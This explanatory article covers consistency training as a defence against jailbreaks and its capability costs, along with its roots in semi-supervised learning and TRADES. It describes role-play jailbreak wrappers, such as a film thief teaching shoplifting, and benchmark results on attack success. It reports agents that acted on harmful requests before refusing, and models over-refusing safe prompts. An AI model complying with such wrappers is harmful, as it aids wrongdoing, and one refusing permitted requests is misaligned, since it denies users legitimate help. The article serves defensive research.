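# Consistency regularization as a safety training method and its capability costs

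## What a consistency loss is and how its cost is measured

Consistency regularization trains a machine-learning model to give the same output for an input and for a changed version of that input. Researchers first used it to learn from unlabelled data, then to make image classifiers robust, and more recently to make language models safer. A language model that refuses a plainly worded harmful request will often comply when the same request is disguised. Since the model already refuses the plain version, training can use that refusal as the target for the disguised version, so nobody has to write new answers by hand.

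A chat model might refuse the request "How do I shoplift without getting caught?" but answer it when a user asks the model to play an old thief training a newcomer in a crime film, and the newcomer asks the same question. The plain request is the *clean prompt*, and the film version is the *wrapped prompt*. A wrapper meant to get around a refusal is a *jailbreak*. Consistency training pushes the model to respond to the wrapped prompt as it responds to the clean one.

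Suppose the owner of a small shop asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of needless refusals, cites nearly the same question as one that a model should answer. It shares most of its vocabulary with the thief's question, and crude safety training will make the model refuse both. Refusing the shop owner is one form of *capability cost*, which is any loss that safety training causes in general ability or in helpfulness on harmless requests.

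### The loss and its three choices

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give a general form that covers most methods of this kind. With slightly simpler symbols it is

L = E[ d( f(x), f(x′) ) ]

Here x is an input and x′ is a changed version of it. The function f gives what should match between the two, either the model's probabilities over possible answers or its internal activations. The function d measures how much they differ, and E is the average over all training pairs. The loss is zero when f gives the same result for both members of every pair. Developers often add this loss to another training term, with a weight that sets how much consistency counts relative to that term.

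Turning this formula into a method requires choosing which changes x′ may contain (the *perturbation set*), which side of the pair is held fixed (the *anchor*), and which measure d to use (the *divergence*).

The perturbation set for shoplifting requests should include the film wrapper but not the change from the thief's question to the shop owner's, which alters few words but changes the right answer. The loss can't detect this, so if a designer pairs the two questions, training will make the model treat them alike, and either the thief gets help or the shop owner gets none. If the set is too narrow, the model learns to ignore the wrappers it has seen but may still be fooled by others. Designers also have to decide how to draw from the set. Many sample from a prepared list, while TRADES, a method for image classifiers, searches for the change that causes the most disagreement.

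Some changes to a prompt should change the answer in a predictable way, so training a model to give the same output would be wrong in those cases. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, has a test of 120 questions in variant wordings, with reordered options, swapped labels and negated yes/no questions. When a question is negated, a consistent model must move its probability from "yes" to "no", so any comparison must undo the change before checking for agreement. Most safety work avoids this problem by using wrappers that don't change the correct response.

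The anchor needs more care than the formula suggests, because the formula is symmetric and the safety problem is not. Suppose the model refuses the clean prompt 99% of the time and the wrapped prompt 40% of the time. Raising the second figure to 99% removes the disagreement. So does lowering the first to 40%, and an optimiser free to adjust both sides may do some of each. The usual remedy is a *stop-gradient*. When the training program works out how to change the model's weights, it treats f(x), the output on the clean prompt, as a fixed number, so the update comes only from the wrapped side:

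L = E[ d( stop-gradient[ f(x) ], f(x′) ) ]

Activation consistency training (ACT) is one of seven methods that Africa and Mani test. It records the model's internal activations on the clean prompt, holds them fixed, and penalises the squared distance between them and the activations on the wrapped prompt.

Even with a stop-gradient, the anchor can change during training because both prompts run through the same weights. An update meant for the wrapped prompt can also shift the answer to the clean one, and the next step then takes its anchor from the shifted model. Taking the anchor from a frozen copy of the original model avoids this drift. The copy is called the *teacher* and the model in training is the *student*. Another common safeguard is a *retain loss*, an extra term that penalises any change in the student's behaviour on harmless data.

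Neither device improves the anchor. If the original model explains shoplifting to anyone who asks, training will teach it to do so when the request has a film wrapper too. As Africa and Mani write, "consistency is not the same as correctness". Training towards the anchor can also help preserve helpfulness. If the training pairs include harmless questions in film wrappers, the anchor for those is a useful answer, so the loss penalises the student for refusing merely because the prompt involves role-play.

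### Forward and reverse KL

When f is a probability distribution over answers, the usual choice for d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For two distributions P and Q it is

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

summed over all answers y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. KL is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical. It is not symmetric, however, so there are two versions. *Forward KL* is KL(anchor || trained model), which penalises the model for missing what the anchor does. *Reverse KL* is KL(trained model || anchor), which penalises the model for doing what the anchor would rarely do.

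A small example shows how much they can differ. Suppose the anchor responds to the shoplifting request with a short refusal 60% of the time, refuses with an explanation 39% of the time, and complies the remaining 1%. Suppose also that there are two students. On the wrapped prompt, Model A mostly complies, while Model B almost always gives a short refusal.

| | Short refusal | Explained refusal | Compliance | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
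|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 2.11 |
| Model B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.13 | 0.44 |

Model A, which helps the thief six times out of ten, is the better match under forward KL, but model B is better by a wide margin under reverse KL.

This is because forward KL weights each answer by how often the anchor gives it, while reverse KL weights it by how often the student does. For model A, the forward KL terms are 0.42 for short refusals, 0.53 for explained refusals and −0.04 for compliance. The anchor almost never complies, so A's compliance hardly affects the sum, which comes almost entirely from the refusals A has lost. Model B rarely gives the explained refusals that the anchor gives 39% of the time, and that term alone is 1.43. Under reverse KL, A's compliance contributes 0.60 × ln 60, or 2.46 nats, because A complies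 with probability 0.60 and the anchor with probability 0.01. B's explained refusals have a weight of only 0.01, so their loss adds almost nothing.

Reverse KL is not safer than forward KL in general, because neither takes into account which answer is harmful. If the anchor gave the shop owner a full answer only 1% of the time, reverse KL would penalize a student for helping just as severely as it penalized A. It also lets explained refusals disappear, although many users would find them more useful than a bare "no". The direction matters only when the match is imperfect, because both versions are zero when student and anchor agree exactly. With enough capacity and training, a student could reach exact agreement on its training prompts under either version. In practice some mismatch usually remains, if only on wrappers that training did not include, and the direction influences what kind.

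Many methods use forward KL without mentioning it. Suppose a developer samples answers from the anchor on the clean prompt and fine-tunes the student to produce them on the wrapped prompt. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) does this with the model's own answers. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average of −ln Q(y), where Q is the student's distribution and the answers y come from the anchor P. Expanding the logarithm in the definition of KL gives

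E over y from P [ −ln Q(y) ] = KL(P || Q) + H(P)

where H(P) is the entropy of the anchor, a measure of how varied its answers are. The student's weights do not affect H(P), so whatever lowers the fine-tuning loss lowers forward KL by the same amount. In the example H(P) is 0.72 nats. The fine-tuning loss is therefore 1.63 for model A and 1.85 for model B, in the same order as before.

The equivalence holds only if answers are sampled from the anchor's unaltered distribution. If the developer always takes the anchor's single most likely answer, the target becomes a short refusal every time instead of the mixture of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The loss is then 1.20 for model A and 0.02 for model B, which reverses their ranking. Low sampling temperatures shift the target in the same direction because they make likely answers even likelier. Two papers can therefore both describe their method as fine-tuning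 on the model's own clean answers and yet use rather different targets.

The direction of the KL also affects where the training text comes from. Forward KL is an average over the teacher's answers, which a developer can generate once, before training. Training on this fixed set is called *off-policy*. Reverse KL is an average over the student's answers, which change as the student trains. The most direct way to estimate it is *on-policy* training, in which the current student generates answers at each stage and the teacher scores them. This is slower because new text must be generated throughout training.

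On-policy training also covers situations that a fixed set leaves out. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each conditioned on what it has written so far. A student that trains only on the anchor's refusals learns how to continue a refusal. If it opens in character as the old thief, it has to continue a text unlike any in its training. On-policy training includes such openings as long as the student still produces them, and the teacher's probabilities provide a signal for what should come next. The direction of KL and the source of the text are separate choices, since a developer can compute either direction token by token on text from either source. When a paper changes both at once, it is unclear which change produced the result.

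### Counting refusals and what they cost

The usual measure of a defence is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which collected jailbreak tactics from real chat logs, used a fine-tuned language model to judge success. The judge receives the plain harmful request and the response to the jailbreak, and decides whether the response sufficiently fulfils the plain request. By this standard, a film scene about shoplifting with no usable method should not count as a success.

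An ASR means little without the number of attempts behind it. Arena, an evaluation company, ran 15 open-weight models as agents on 735 harmful requests, five times each, in a sandbox with no network connection. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, the models complied in about 15% of runs on average, but they complied at least once in five tries on 28.8% of requests. For the most compliant model, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, the two figures were 44.2% and 68.3%. If every request had had the same 44.2% chance of success on each try, about 95% of them would have succeeded at least once in five tries. The model therefore refuses some requests almost every time and complies with others almost at once, which an average over single runs conceals. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, explicitly reports the chance of a break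 within one attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, it gives 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

The Arena test also showed a problem with judging agents only by their closing message. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 29.5% of cases, a model refused only after it had already taken an action, so a judge that read only the closing message would miss the action and record a refusal.

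How the attacks were produced matters at least as much as how many there were. A *static* test uses a fixed list of prompts, written before the defence existed or without regard to it. An *adaptive attack* searches for prompts that work on the particular model under test, and keeps searching when the model refuses. The difference is especially important for consistency training because the perturbation set is itself a list of attacks. If the test wrappers resemble the training wrappers, a low ASR shows that the model has learned to ignore those wrappers, but not what a determined attacker could find outside the set. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) offers one way to measure this by ranking frontier models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were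 each jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so ASR should be reported alongside results on harmless requests. *Over-refusal* is the refusal of requests that a model could safely answer. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions about killing weeds or a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts that differ from them as little as possible. With its original system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. An early Mistral model refused almost none of the safe prompts, which on their own would have made it look close to ideal, but it also complied with more unsafe prompts than any other model tested.

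XSTest has since become too easy, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which draws on responses from 81 models, marks it as saturated. The test would still reveal severe damage to a model's judgement, but it might miss a small shift towards caution because good models now easily recognise its prompts as safe. Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench to test harmless prompts that are closer to what a model would refuse. They had a lightly moderated model write harmful prompts and rewrite each into five harmless ones that might still trigger a refusal, then kept the 80,000 that a panel of three other models voted safe. A subset of about 1,000 contains only prompts that at least three leading models had refused, and a separate set of 600 harmful prompts checks for indiscriminate compliance. By the paper's estimate, about 2% of the supposedly safe prompts are harmful.

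Across the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones was 0.89. Most developers had made their models safer while also making them refuse more harmless prompts. This pattern comes from models of 2023 and 2024 and need not hold for every training method. But it sets a standard for consistency training, which should lower ASR with a smaller rise in over-refusal than the pattern predicts.

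Wrapped training prompts are most likely to cause a failure that neither benchmark was made to detect. If every role-play in the training data ends in a refusal, the student can reach a low loss by learning to refuse all role-play. Testing for this requires harmless requests in jailbreak form, such as a film scene in which a store detective explains to a new guard what to watch for. WildJailbreak, the dataset of 262,000 prompt–response pairs from *WildTeaming at Scale*, has harmful and harmless requests, each in plain and adversarial form. The adversarial harmless requests test whether the student responds to the content or to the wrapper.

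All these tests count refusals and don't measure the quality of the answers. Röttger and colleagues score any direct attempt as full compliance, "regardless of how accurate or relevant the answer is". That is reasonable for a test of refusal, but a student that has become vague or wrong on harmless questions can still get a perfect score. Keyword matching, which takes little compute to run over thousands of responses, measures even less, since it only looks for phrases of apology. It still agrees quite well with a stronger judge. Cui and colleagues found that it differed from GPT-4's verdicts by 2.4% on one model and 1.2% on another.

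General benchmarks, which are meant to fill this gap, can miss needless caution. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus up to 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals. With all 2,000 included, accuracy fell from 77.16% to 77.09% on BoolQ (yes/no reading questions), from 79.65% to 79.33% on PIQA (physical common sense), and from 34.8% to 34.6% on OpenBookQA (science questions). Yet the same model gave needlessly cautious answers to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest. The benchmarks missed this because their questions do not sound dangerous, and because they are usually scored by comparing the probabilities of given options, so the model cannot refuse. A flat benchmark score rules out broad damage to knowledge and reasoning, but not needless caution in cases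 like the shop owner's.

A fair account of a safety method needs at least an attack success rate, an over-refusal rate and some measure of answer quality, but there is no agreed way to weigh these against one another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that gains in safety can reduce accuracy and that no framework exists for handling such trade-offs. One recent attempt to combine measures is the Safety Index, which Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026). It merges the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless requests of the same type. The company says it included compliance because a model that refused everything would otherwise come top. Four of the index's five evaluations are adapted from public ones, including OR-Bench, and the fifth is the company's own test of whether refusals hold under common jailbreak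 techniques.

The index takes a weighted mean that favours refusals. Suppose refusals counted twice as much as compliance in a simple average. A method that raised the refusal rate by six points and lowered the compliance rate by ten would improve the score by two thirds of a point. Whether that is a good trade depends on the product, so readers need both rates to judge it. The heavy weight on refusals makes more sense because Artificial Analysis restricts the index to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user brings, for a later version, although this is one of the main behaviours that consistency training aims to remove. Open-weight models are tested without any external safety filter, while proprietary models are tested through their developers' services, where a filter may cause some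 of the refusals. Consistency training changes only the model's weights, so the open-weight scores are cleaner evidence of its effect.

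## Agreement on unlabelled data in semi-supervised learning

Consistency losses come from semi-supervised learning, in which a developer has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Photographs, for example, are easy to collect, but a person has to label each one. Without a label, there is no right answer to check a classifier's output against, but the classifier can still learn that a photograph and a slightly shifted copy of it show the same thing. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to a 2014 paper by Philip Bachman, Ouais Alsharif and Doina Precup.

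### Unsupervised Data Augmentation

The method that Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) describe in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, or UDA, is a good one to go through in detail because it works on both text and images. Each training step uses a small labelled batch and a larger unlabelled one. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the batches hold 64 and 448 images. The labelled batch gives the ordinary classification loss. For each unlabelled example u, the model makes one prediction on u and another on a heavily altered copy u′, and the loss penalises the second for differing from the first:

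L = E[ −ln p(y | x) ] + λ E[ CE( stop-gradient[ p(· | u) ], p(· | u′) ) ]

x is a labelled example with label y, and the weight λ is 1 in most experiments. CE is cross-entropy, and minimizing it is equivalent to minimizing forward KL because the anchor is constant within each step. UDA has no frozen teacher, so the anchor gets better or worse with the model.

*Confidence masking* drops an unlabelled example from the loss unless the model gives some class a probability above a threshold, which is 0.8 for CIFAR-10. *Sharpening* divides the raw scores behind each remaining anchor by a temperature of 0.4, so the model trains towards a more confident version of its own prediction. For example, if the model gives a picture an 85% chance of being a cat, 10% a dog and 5% a deer, the picture passes the threshold and sharpening turns the anchor into roughly 99.4%, 0.5% and 0.1%. At 75% cat, the picture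 would drop out of that step, though it could return later if the model became more confident about it.

When labels are very scarce, the model may memorise them long before it has learned much from the unlabelled data. Xie and colleagues therefore leave out any labelled example that the model already classifies correctly and confidently, using a confidence threshold that rises during training. On Yelp-5, where the task is to predict a review's star rating, this cut the error from 50.81% to 41.35%. Training on the labels alone gave 50.80%, so the consistency loss seems not to have helped there without this schedule.

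For images, the perturbation set is RandAugment, which randomly picks from 15 operations such as rotating, shearing and changing colours. For most text tasks it is back-translation, in which a translation model turns an English review into French and back, usually producing a paraphrase.

Using Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA), Xie and colleagues reached an error rate of 4.20% on IMDb film reviews with 20 labelled reviews and the unlabelled ones. The best earlier model that didn't use BERT, Google's pretrained language model, had an error rate of 4.32% with 25,000 labels. Much of UDA's accuracy came from pretraining, though. The 4.20% result used a large BERT that had already been trained further on unlabelled reviews, and this model had an error rate of 6.50% with the same 20 labels but no UDA. When the model started from random weights, UDA reduced the error rate by much more, from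 43.27% to 25.23%, but still left it far higher.

On CIFAR-10, UDA had an error of 5.43% with 250 labels and 4.32% with 4,000. Ordinary training on all 50,000 labels gave 5.36%, or 4.23% with RandAugment. On the much larger ImageNet, UDA raised accuracy from 58.84% to 68.78% with a tenth of the images labelled. The 250-label CIFAR-10 figure deserves some caution, because Sohn and colleagues got 8.82% when they reimplemented UDA in the same codebase as the other methods they compared. They also found that the optimiser and weight decay, which papers often mention only in passing, affect results considerably.

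The choice of perturbation made a large difference. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels and the same consistency framework, cropping and flipping gave an error rate of 10.94%, blanking out patches gave 5.43%, and RandAugment gave 4.32%.

### Other anchors and other changes

UDA's relatives differ mainly in where the anchor comes from and how the input changes.

| Method | Anchor | Change to the input | Divergence | Gradient through anchor? |
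|---|---|---|---|---|
| Π-model | Current prediction on a second noisy copy | Small random shifts and noise | Squared error | Yes |
| Temporal ensembling | Running average of past predictions | Small random shifts and noise | Squared error | No |
| Mean Teacher | Prediction from averaged weights | Small random shifts and noise | Squared error, mostly | No |
| Virtual adversarial training | Current prediction on the clean input | Worst small change | Forward KL | No |
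| UDA | Current prediction, sharpened | Strong augmentation | Forward KL | No |
| FixMatch | Most likely class, if confident | Strong augmentation | Forward KL to a hard label | No |

*Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Laine and Aila, 2016) introduced the first two methods in the table under the names Π-model and temporal ensembling. The Π-model runs each image through the network twice, with different random noise, and adjusts the weights through both runs. The squared error between the two outputs is symmetric, so neither is the anchor. Temporal ensembling replaces one of the runs with an average of the model's predictions for that image from earlier passes through the data. This average is less noisy than any single prediction, and training treats it as a constant. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, temporal ensembling reduced the error to 12.16%, from 34.85% for training on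 the labels alone.

Those averages change only once per pass, which is slow on a large dataset. Mean Teacher, from Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, averages the weights instead:

θ′ₜ = α θ′ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) θₜ

The student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ′. With α at 0.999 for most of training, the teacher's weights are a slowly changing average of the student's recent weights. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, training on 250 labels alone gave 27.77% error, while the Π-model gave 9.69% and Mean Teacher 4.35% with the same number of labels. Mean Teacher both averages the weights and stops the gradient through the anchor, so this comparison can't show how much each change contributed. Tarvainen and Valpola also tried KL on SVHN and found that squared error worked better. They suspect that KL doesn't discount the teacher's overconfidence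 enough, but did not test this.

Virtual adversarial training keeps the same anchor but improves the choice of change. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) replaces random noise with the change r, no longer than a limit ε, that maximises KL( p(· | u) || p(· | u + r) ). An exact search would take a lot of computation, but for small r the divergence is approximately quadratic in r, so the method can estimate its steepest direction with one extra backward pass. Training then lowers the divergence while holding the anchor and r constant. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels and no image augmentation, the error was 18.56% with random changes and 14.87% with worst-case changes of the same size.

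FixMatch simplifies UDA. The model classifies a lightly shifted image, and any class given a probability of at least 0.95 becomes the label for a heavily altered copy. No gradient can pass through this label, because picking the top class is a step function. A hard label has zero entropy, so the cross-entropy loss equals forward KL. Reverse KL would be infinite whenever the model gave any probability to another class. On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, FixMatch had 5.07% error, compared with the 8.82% that Sohn and colleagues measured for UDA.

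### Why agreement raises accuracy

In all of these experiments the consistency loss made the classifier better at its main task, which is surprising for a constraint. Xie and colleagues explain this with a graph in which each possible input is a point, and a line joins two points if augmentation can turn one into the other. If augmentation never changes the label, no line joins points from different classes, so a single label can spread to every point connected to it. Augmenting labelled data reaches only the immediate neighbours of the labelled points, but a consistency loss on unlabelled data also links those neighbours to their own neighbours.

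The chance that a new example falls in a group with no label is Σ Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)ᵐ, where m is the number of labels and Pᵢ is the probability of group i. With 40 randomly drawn labels, this is about 1.5% for 10 equally likely groups and about 67% for 100. Stronger augmentation connects more points, leaving fewer groups, which fits the results for cropping and RandAugment. Real networks don't spread labels this perfectly, so the formula is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them.

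The gain is therefore largest when most of the training inputs are unlabelled. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, temporal ensembling only reduced the error from 6.05% to 5.60%. A safety method that trains a finished language model towards its own fixed answers provides much less new information about the task, so there is less reason to expect the model's general ability to improve.

### Changes that alter the label

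If augmentation changes the label, the graph gains an edge between two classes, and wrong labels can spread across it. Suppose back-translation turns "not bad at all" into "bad". The loss then trains the model to label a negative sentence positive, and it reinforces this error more strongly the more reliably the model classifies the original.

Xie and colleagues ran into this problem when they tuned back-translation. Sampling at a temperature of 0 produced valid paraphrases that were all identical, while a temperature of 1 produced more variety but made the text barely readable. Temperatures from 0.7 to 0.9 worked best. For DBPedia, where the task is to identify an article's topic, they replaced uninformative words and tried to keep the keywords, since changing those could change the topic.

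Miyato and colleagues varied ε, the limit on perturbation size, on SVHN and CIFAR-10. As ε increased, performance improved up to a point and then worsened. On CIFAR-10, the best ε produced images "on the verge of total corruption", and larger values forced the model to give the same answer on images that no longer looked natural. This is only indirect evidence about wrong labels, because an unrecognizable image has no label rather than a different one. But it shows that the most useful perturbation set can be close to a harmful one.

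### Anchors that are wrong

Even a harmless change does damage if the anchor is wrong, because the model learns to repeat its mistake on every altered copy. In a process called *confirmation bias*, the model becomes more confident in the mistake, which makes it a stronger target in later steps. Tarvainen and Valpola warned that if the model's own targets outweigh the real labels, they can prevent the model from learning anything new.

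Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) measured the effect in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* by training a CIFAR-10 classifier on its own predictions from the previous pass. This is pseudo-labelling without a separate consistency term, but the anchor has the same weakness. With 4,000 real labels, the error was 11.40%, compared with 19.26% for labels alone. With 500, it was 52.44%, compared with 43.64%. The labels-only figures come from the test set and a somewhat different training recipe, so the comparison is rough, but the reversal is large. They also found that the model's certainty on the images it got wrong rose dramatically during training.

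Their two remedies weakened the model's influence on its own targets. The first was mixup, which trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. The second was to include at least 16 labelled images in every batch of 100, where random sampling would have included about one. With 500 labels, mixup alone reduced the error to 32.10%, extra labelled images alone reduced it to 35.08%, and both together reduced it to 13.68%.

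The few real labels strongly affect the result because every later anchor is derived from them. Sohn and colleagues ran FixMatch with one labelled image per class. With the same unlabelled images and loss, median accuracy was 78% when the ten labelled images were typical of their classes and 10%, the same as guessing, when they were outliers.

Randomly wrong human labels do much less harm. When Laine and Aila randomised half the SVHN labels, temporal ensembling lost almost no accuracy, and with 80% randomised it still classified over 90% of images correctly. Random errors are spread across the classes, so the correct label is still the most common one in each cluster of similar images. A model's own errors tend to be the same across similar images, so they don't cancel out.

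Several design choices are best understood as ways to protect the anchor. Laine and Aila increased the weight of the consistency loss slowly from zero, because otherwise the network got stuck in a state where it classified nothing meaningfully. A model can be perfectly consistent by giving every image the same output. In FixMatch, the confidence threshold has a similar effect because few images pass it early in training. The anchor also needs a less altered view of the image than the student gets. When Sohn and colleagues took the label from the heavily altered copy, training diverged. When they used lightly altered copies for both the label and the student's prediction, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%.

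### After pretraining

Most of these methods were designed for image networks trained from random weights, which few developers now use. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested FixMatch and three successors on two pretrained vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. They chose six datasets on which the pretrained models did poorly without further training, and tuned every method without extra labels. Fine-tuning on the few labelled images alone often matched or beat the semi-supervised methods, even though those also used the unlabelled images. Updating only a small part of the network improved both approaches, which then performed about equally well.

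There was a hint of this in the UDA results, where the BERT that had already trained on unlabelled reviews improved only from 32.39% to 32.08% error on Yelp-5. Zhang and colleagues suspect that noisy targets from unlabelled data damage what a pretrained model has already learned. They got better results on most of their tasks by fine-tuning several pretrained models on the labelled images, combining the models' predictions on the unlabelled images, and training one model on those combined predictions.

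## Agreement under worst-case image changes in TRADES

The semi-supervised methods mostly alter images at random, but an attacker chooses the change that does the most damage. Someone with access to a classifier's weights can usually find a change too small for a person to notice that turns a correct answer into a wrong one. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that labels 95% of clean images correctly gets fewer than 1% right when every image has such a change. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a consistency loss called TRADES to resist these attacks. Like virtual adversarial training, it searches for the change that causes the most disagreement, but virtual adversarial training does so to reduce the need for labels.

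### From robust error to a consistency loss

The derivation starts with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The classifier computes a score f(x), and the sign of the score is its answer. The *natural error* is the chance that this answer is wrong on a clean image. The *robust error* is the chance that the answer is wrong somewhere within a distance ε of the image. Since the clean image is itself within that distance, every natural error is also a robust error. The remaining robust errors are images that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. Zhang and colleagues call their share the *boundary error*, so

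robust error = natural error + boundary error

Neither term on the right is suitable for training as it stands, because both count mistakes, and a count doesn't change smoothly with the weights. For the natural error the usual substitute is a smooth classification loss. For the boundary error, notice that an attack succeeds only if some nearby x′ gets a score of the opposite sign, which makes the product f(x)f(x′) zero or negative. Take any decreasing, non-negative function φ that is at least 1 at zero. Then

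boundary error ≤ E[ max over x′ of φ( f(x) f(x′) / λ ) ]

for any positive λ. The true label has dropped out, which leaves a consistency loss between x and x′.

For more than two classes, the method replaces φ with a loss between probability distributions. With β for 1/λ, and KL as the measure of disagreement, the loss is

L = E[ CE( f(x), y ) + β max over δ of KL( f(x) || f(x + δ) ) ]

where f(x) is now a set of class probabilities and no pixel of δ may exceed ε. Zhang and colleagues describe this extension as a heuristic. Their theorem covers the two-class version with an exact maximum, so it motivates the loss for a deep network without guaranteeing anything about the result.

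Training alternates between two steps. The inner step searches for the worst δ for each image, using *projected gradient descent* (PGD). The disagreement and its gradient are both zero at the original image, so the search first adds a tiny amount of random noise. On each iteration, it computes how the disagreement depends on each pixel, moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases it, and pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. For CIFAR-10, the search runs for ten iterations with a step size of 0.007 and ε at 0.031. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so this ε is about 8/255 of the full brightness range.

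The outer step holds the attacked image fixed and updates the weights to reduce the whole loss. The worst change depends on the current weights, so the search must be repeated for each batch. Adversarial training of this kind typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

### Is the clean prediction an anchor?

As written above, the second term is forward KL with the clean prediction as the anchor. The original paper instead writes a general loss between f(x) and f(x′), uses cross-entropy in its experiments, and notes that the two arguments can be swapped. Later papers differ on the order. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) puts the attacked prediction first, while *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) uses both orders in different places.

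Some of the confusion may come from PyTorch, the library that most of this research uses. Its KL function takes the log-probabilities of the trained side first and the target second, so code that passes "attacked, clean" computes KL(clean || attacked). The official TRADES code uses this order, and so does the attack step in torchattacks, a separate library of attacks.

The order matters less than it would with a fixed anchor, because the published TRADES algorithm has no stop-gradient in its outer step and differentiates the whole sum with respect to the weights. *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond* (2021) splits the resulting gradient into two parts, one with the clean prediction held constant and the other with the attacked prediction held constant. Training can therefore also reduce the disagreement by making the clean prediction less confident. The loss on the true label counteracts this, so a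 method without labels would need another way to keep the clean prediction from becoming less confident.

Cross-entropy and KL are also no longer interchangeable. With the clean prediction as the target, they differ by that prediction's entropy, which was constant in UDA but here depends on the weights. Using cross-entropy therefore also rewards confident predictions on clean images.

### What β buys

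Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and attacked each trained model with 20 steps of PGD. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under attack. Clean accuracy minus robust accuracy gives the part of the boundary error that this attack found.

| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Boundary error (points) |
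|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 64.78 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | 46.41 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 42.33 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 37.00 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 34.15 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 31.08 |

At first, raising β improves robust accuracy much more than it reduces clean accuracy. Going from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points, while going from 2 to 5 adds 2.4 points and lowers clean accuracy by 3.5. The boundary error keeps falling as β rises, but at the highest values much of the fall comes from images that the model now gets wrong even without an attack.

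On a larger network, TRADES reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy with β = 1, and 84.92% and 56.61% with β = 6. Standard adversarial training, which attacks each image and then trains the model to give the attacked copy its true label, had reached 87.30% and 47.04% with the same architecture. TRADES with β = 1 was therefore slightly better on both measures. Raising β to 6 added a further 7.5 points of robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

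Changing the divergence has had a smaller effect than changing β. *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization* (Picot, Messina and colleagues, 2021) replaced KL with a symmetric distance between the two distributions and raised robust accuracy by up to about 2 points.

### Too much invariance

Only the label term in the TRADES loss keeps the model from giving every image the same answer, and a larger β reduces that term's relative influence. Picot and colleagues show this effect in a simple logistic model, where a very high weight makes the output almost independent of the input.

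That explains why an extreme β is harmful, but not why a moderate one would be. One possibility is that the perturbation set includes changes that alter the true label. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the inputs are points on a line and the true label alternates in stripes of width ε. An attacker who can move a point by ε can always reach a stripe with the other label. A classifier that has learned the stripes perfectly therefore has a natural error of 0% and a robust error of 100%. One that always answers "positive" has 50% for both, so it has the lower robust error even though it ignores the input.

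Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this can happen with real images. They made small changes to handwritten digits that altered the class according to human labellers, but robustly trained models kept giving the old answer. Training had made these models too invariant to changes that should have altered their answers, which is the same mistake as pairing the thief's question with the shop owner's.

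In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang and colleagues (2022) attribute the conflict between robustness and accuracy to the definition of robust error, which compares the model's answer on x′ with the label of x. They propose comparing it with the true label distribution at x′ instead. Under that definition, the classifier that had learned the stripes would have no error of either kind. But nobody knows the true distribution at every attacked point, so any training method based on this idea has to approximate it.

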